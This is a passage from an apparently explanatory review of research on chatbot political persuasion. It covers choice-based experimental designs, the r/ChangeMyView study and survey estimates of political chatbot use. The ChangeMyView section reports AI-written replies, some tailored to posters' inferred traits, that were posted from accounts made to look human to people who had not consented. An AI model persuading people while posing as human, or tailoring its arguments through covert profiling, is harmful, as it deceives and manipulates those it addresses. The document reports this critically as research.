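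Political scientists developed these designs to study partisan television. In *Changing Minds or Changing Channels?* (2013), Kevin Arceneaux and Martin Johnson let some participants switch from political programmes to entertainment, which reduced the programmes' overall effect. They also found that political programmes had more influence on people who preferred entertainment than on people who liked political programmes.

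Justin de Benedictis-Kessner and colleagues (2019) asked people what they would prefer to watch, then assigned them either to watch a set programme or to choose one. Their design works with more than two options and allows for people who say they prefer one thing and then pick another. Partisan media influenced both its usual audience and people who would normally avoid it. If chatbots work the same way, the people they would persuade most may be the least likely to start a conversation with one.

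None of the chatbot experiments described so far had an arm of this kind. The Meta campaigns recorded how many people chose to talk but not how their opinions changed. The eight-week experiment let participants choose their topics but not whether the assistant would argue with them.

Estimates for choosers can be imprecise because the formula divides by the share who choose. If a tenth of people do, a margin of error of 1.5 points becomes 15. Asking everyone about their preferences beforehand would help, because researchers could then look at likely choosers in the other two arms as well. The alternatives also need to be realistic, since someone who picks politics over a chat about dogs in a paid survey might never pick it over watching a film at home.

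### A forum where people ask to be challenged

On r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million members, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their view, even in part, they award it a symbol called a delta. *Can AI Change Your View?* describes an experiment run there between November 2024 and March 2025. AI models wrote replies, and the researchers posted them from accounts that appeared to belong to people. The people who received these replies had not consented. After the forum's moderators objected, the researchers decided not to publish the study formally.

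The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of AI reply. Deltas went to 16.8 percent of ordinary replies, 18.0 percent of replies tailored to the poster's inferred age, politics and other traits, and 9.0 percent of replies from a model trained on past comments that had earned deltas. Human comments earned deltas 2.7 percent of the time.

The researchers replied to 1,061 posts, but these rates cover only the 478 that were not later deleted. The deleted posts were excluded after assignment, and a poster who disliked the replies may have been more likely to delete the post. If each kind of reply lost the same share of posts and none of the deleted ones would have led to a delta, the three rates would fall to 7.6, 8.1 and 4.1 percent, still above the reported human rate.

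The comparison with humans has other weaknesses. The study did not randomly assign posts to receive AI or human replies. The human rate covers everyone who commented, including people who put in little effort, while each AI reply was chosen as the best of 16 drafts. A delta also doesn't show what the poster would have thought without the reply. Someone already close to changing their mind might have given the delta to a human comment instead.

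The forum avoids one weakness of paid experiments, since nobody paid the posters to read the replies. But the posters had asked for counterarguments, so they were almost certain to read them. The results describe people who would choose the persuasive conversation in a Gaines and Kuklinski design, and can't be assumed to hold for people who would rather not have it.

### How often people discuss politics with chatbots

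Estimates of political use vary with what researchers count as politics. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude from the last week of September 2026. Elections or voting came up in 0.51 percent of the conversations, and politics, public policy or social issues more broadly came up in 5.75 percent. Only 0.01 percent asked for a voting recommendation. On Velez and colleagues' own platform, 0.74 percent of conversations during the eight weeks were about the midterm elections.

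Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* used Anthropic data from April and May 2026. Politics and public records made up about half a percent of American conversations with Claude, about the same as home furnishing. Only 3 percent of the political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. In states that held primary elections in May, the political share rose by about 20 percent compared with states that voted later.

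In *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, Zu (2026) found political content in 3.9 percent of 4.3 million conversations from public datasets covering 2023 to 2025. The definition included practical matters such as drafting a complaint to a government agency. Users asked for information or help with documents far more often than they gave an opinion. After news organisations called the 2024 presidential election, Americans did not bring up politics much more often, but when they did, they were more likely to state a view. The datasets don't represent all chatbot users, because they contain only conversations that people agreed to release or chose to share.

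Surveys count people instead of conversations and give higher figures. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), a poll of 1,000 American adults in April, 56 percent said they never used chatbots to inform themselves about politics, and 63 percent were not comfortable using one to help choose a candidate. In a May poll reported in Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, 15 percent of voters planned to get political information from chatbots. The two kinds of figures are compatible because someone who has 200 conversations a year and asks about an election once counts as a political user in a survey, even though politics makes up half a percent of that person's conversations.

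Neither kind of figure measures how often a chatbot makes a persuasive case. In most of these conversations, people ask for facts, and a factual answer may change a vote even when the chatbot isn't trying to persuade, especially in a local race where the voter knows nothing about the candidates. Paid experiments on heated national issues provide little evidence about such cases.

The share of American adults who have used a chatbot has also grown, from 33 percent in 2024 to 49 percent in 2026 (Guskin and Schreier, 2026, *Americans are increasingly using AI bots*). In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), about a quarter of adults said they used a chatbot daily, and 13 percent used one to get news. Just before the midterm elections, McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that millions of Americans were using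 AI for election information and that chatbots were recommending candidates.

People can get AI answers without opening a chatbot. Caucus AI expects many more voters to see election information in the AI summaries above ordinary search results. These summaries reach people who would never start a political conversation with a machine, but the summaries are short and don't answer objections, so they may not have the same effects as a ten-minute chat.
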